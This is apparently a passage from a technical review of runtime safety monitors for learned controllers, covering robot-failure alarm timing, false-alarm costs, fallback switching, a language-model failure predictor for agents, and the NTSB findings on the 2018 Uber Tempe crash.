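Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether alarms come while a robot can still complete its task. They used two vision-language-action models in a simulator, where they could return to an earlier moment and try a different response:

1. The robot attempts a task, with a limit of 220 steps. The researchers save the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps.
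2. They restore a saved state and run the attempt from there several times, usually with small random disturbances. In some runs the model simply continues. In others the arm first pauses, puts down anything it is holding and backs away.
3. They call the state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success in the remaining time is at least 50%.
4. The last recoverable state in a failed attempt marks the latest point at which one of these responses would still have been likely to work.

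The study contains 1,562 original attempts, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 runs from restored states. In the main test of one model, 66 attempts failed. Of these, 14 had a recoverable state if the model continued, and 34 did if it could also use the scripted recovery. For the other 32, neither response met the 50% criterion at any saved point.

Among those 34 failures, the median last recoverable state was at step 64. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for some time did so at step 133 on average in the failures it detected. The scripted recovery also made matters worse in a test with strong disturbances to the robot's movements, reducing the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

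The paper also calculates whether stopping the robot and starting again is worthwhile. It measures losses in resets, and weights time so that a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset. In 1,000 attempts with the main model, about 137 would fail. A perfect detector that stopped each of these immediately would save 220 steps per failure, equivalent to about 31 resets in total. Each false alarm uses up a reset and a fresh attempt, equivalent to about 1.3 resets, so false alarms in 24 of the 863 successful attempts, or 2.8%, would cancel the saving. This limit rises to 3.3% if false alarms come early, and for the other model it is between 2.0% and 2.4%.

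The real monitors did not meet this standard. The one that tracked the arm's movement had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, but because it detected some failures late and missed others, it needed a rate of at most 1.01%. A monitor that read the model's internal activations ranked failures well, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5% on new data. That data came from held-out tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. Acting on this monitor's alarms added about half a reset per completed task.

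In the main tests of both models, no monitor did demonstrably better than never intervening. The monitors did much better when alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, but still not demonstrably better than never intervening. Monitors were more useful when failures were common. In one test where 34% of attempts failed, the activation monitor did better than never intervening.

These losses include only time and resets. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so the results do not rule out using a monitor where a failure could injure someone. A much higher false-alarm rate may be acceptable in that case, but a late alarm is no more useful.

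When the model could only continue, every monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the failures where the researchers could compare the two times. But in the tests of the first model, an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because recovery often became impossible early. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a monitor's timing with random alarms on the same attempts. In the main test, the activation monitor's timing was within the range expected by chance, so its late alarms don't show that it was unusually slow.

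### Switching too early

The opposite mistake is to interrupt a controller that would have recovered. How long the interruption lasts depends on the switch. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched switches, which return control as soon as the triggering condition clears, from latched ones, which return it only when a separate condition is met. Latching prevents rapid switching back and forth, but it can turn a brief disturbance into a long interruption.

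*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated spacecraft. The learned controller identifies faults in the equipment that moves the spacecraft and adapts to them. It recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed a command's effect, within the range of faults used in training. But adapting takes time, and a shield that latches into a safe holding mode can stop the controller before it succeeds.

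The proposed solution is a recovery deadline set by conformal prediction. The basic idea is the ranking argument used for alarm thresholds. Suppose engineers record how long the controller took to recover from 99 faults and set the deadline at the 95th-shortest time. If the next successful recovery is exchangeable with those, it has at most a 5% chance of taking longer than the deadline. The shield waits until the deadline and takes over only if the controller has not recovered. Shojaei reports that such a deadline, combined with a rule that allows for adaptation, kept the controller 94.5% autonomous while catching cases where it did not recover.

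In the simple version, the 5% limits needless interruptions but does not show that the fallback will still work at the deadline. If successful recoveries can take 40 seconds but the fallback has to start within 30, the shield must act at 30 seconds and interrupt some recoveries that would have succeeded. A spacecraft drifting far from any obstacle may have time to spare, but an aircraft taxiing towards a fuel truck has only the margin left by the stopping-distance calculation.

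Engineers can avoid some of these interruptions by providing more than one fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex design that lets the main controller act as long as at least one of several fallbacks could recover from the result. The design also recalculates the safe region for current conditions while the system runs. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a method that chooses when to switch partly by comparing the results of recovering and of continuing with the current controller.

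Interruptions can also harm software agents, even when the system can undo an action. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94. After an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On one set of questions, an agent's success rate fell from 64% to about 38% with the first method and no higher with the second. The result depends on a simple balance:

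> Change in success rate = (failure rate × share of failures rescued) − (success rate × share of successes disrupted)

In a trial on simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time without intervention. Interventions turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures, raising its overall success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. At the same rates, interventions would lower the success rate of an agent that failed only 10% of the time by about 49 points. Safety-critical components are supposed to fail rarely, so a fallback for them has to do very little damage when nothing is wrong.

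### Twenty needless stops for each needed one

Suppose the taxiing network makes a dangerous error on 1 run in 1,000, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 2% of safe runs. In 100,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe. Even if the monitor catches all 100 dangerous runs, it also stops about 2,000 safe ones, which is about 20 needless stops for each needed one. If a better network made a tenth as many dangerous errors, the ratio would rise to about 200 to 1, even though the monitor would be no worse.

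At an airport with 50 such runs a day, staff would see a needless stop every day and a needed one about every 20 days. The stops could still be worthwhile. If each needless stop cost £1,000 in delays, preventing one dangerous run would cost about £20,000, far less than a serious accident. But staff would see the delays every day and little evidence of any accident the monitor had prevented.

Staff who assume an alarm is false will be right about 95% of the time. They may respond slowly, ask engineers to raise the threshold, or turn the monitor off. If a monitor has a 5% miss rate and staff turn it off for half of all runs, the system's miss rate rises to 52.5%, even though the monitor is still correctly calibrated whenever it is on.

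Managers who count only delays may reach the same decision by calculation. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data. A company that wants to keep its monitor on therefore has to include the cost of rare accidents in the calculation or make false alarms less disruptive. One way to do the latter is to wait briefly to confirm each alarm, but this uses time that the fallback may need.

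### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
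|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. |
| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay before any emergency response. |
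| 0.2 | The delay ended. The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The human operator took the steering wheel. |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her. Uber had introduced the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the system gave no alert when the delay began, and the operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

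The recorded speeds imply that the pedestrian was more than 100 metres away when radar first detected her, but only about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency. The car would have needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking on that road, even if the brakes had responded instantly. It covered about 19 metres during the delay. The car had therefore lost most of its chance to stop before the delay began, but earlier braking could still have reduced the force of the impact. Uber's software was not designed to brake hard if it could not avoid the collision.

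The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had also fitted an emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably shows the best that the system could have done.

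After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the impact, and kept Volvo's system on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour, a car braking fully on the Tempe road would stop in about 7 metres, which leaves much more time to confirm a hazard before it has to brake.
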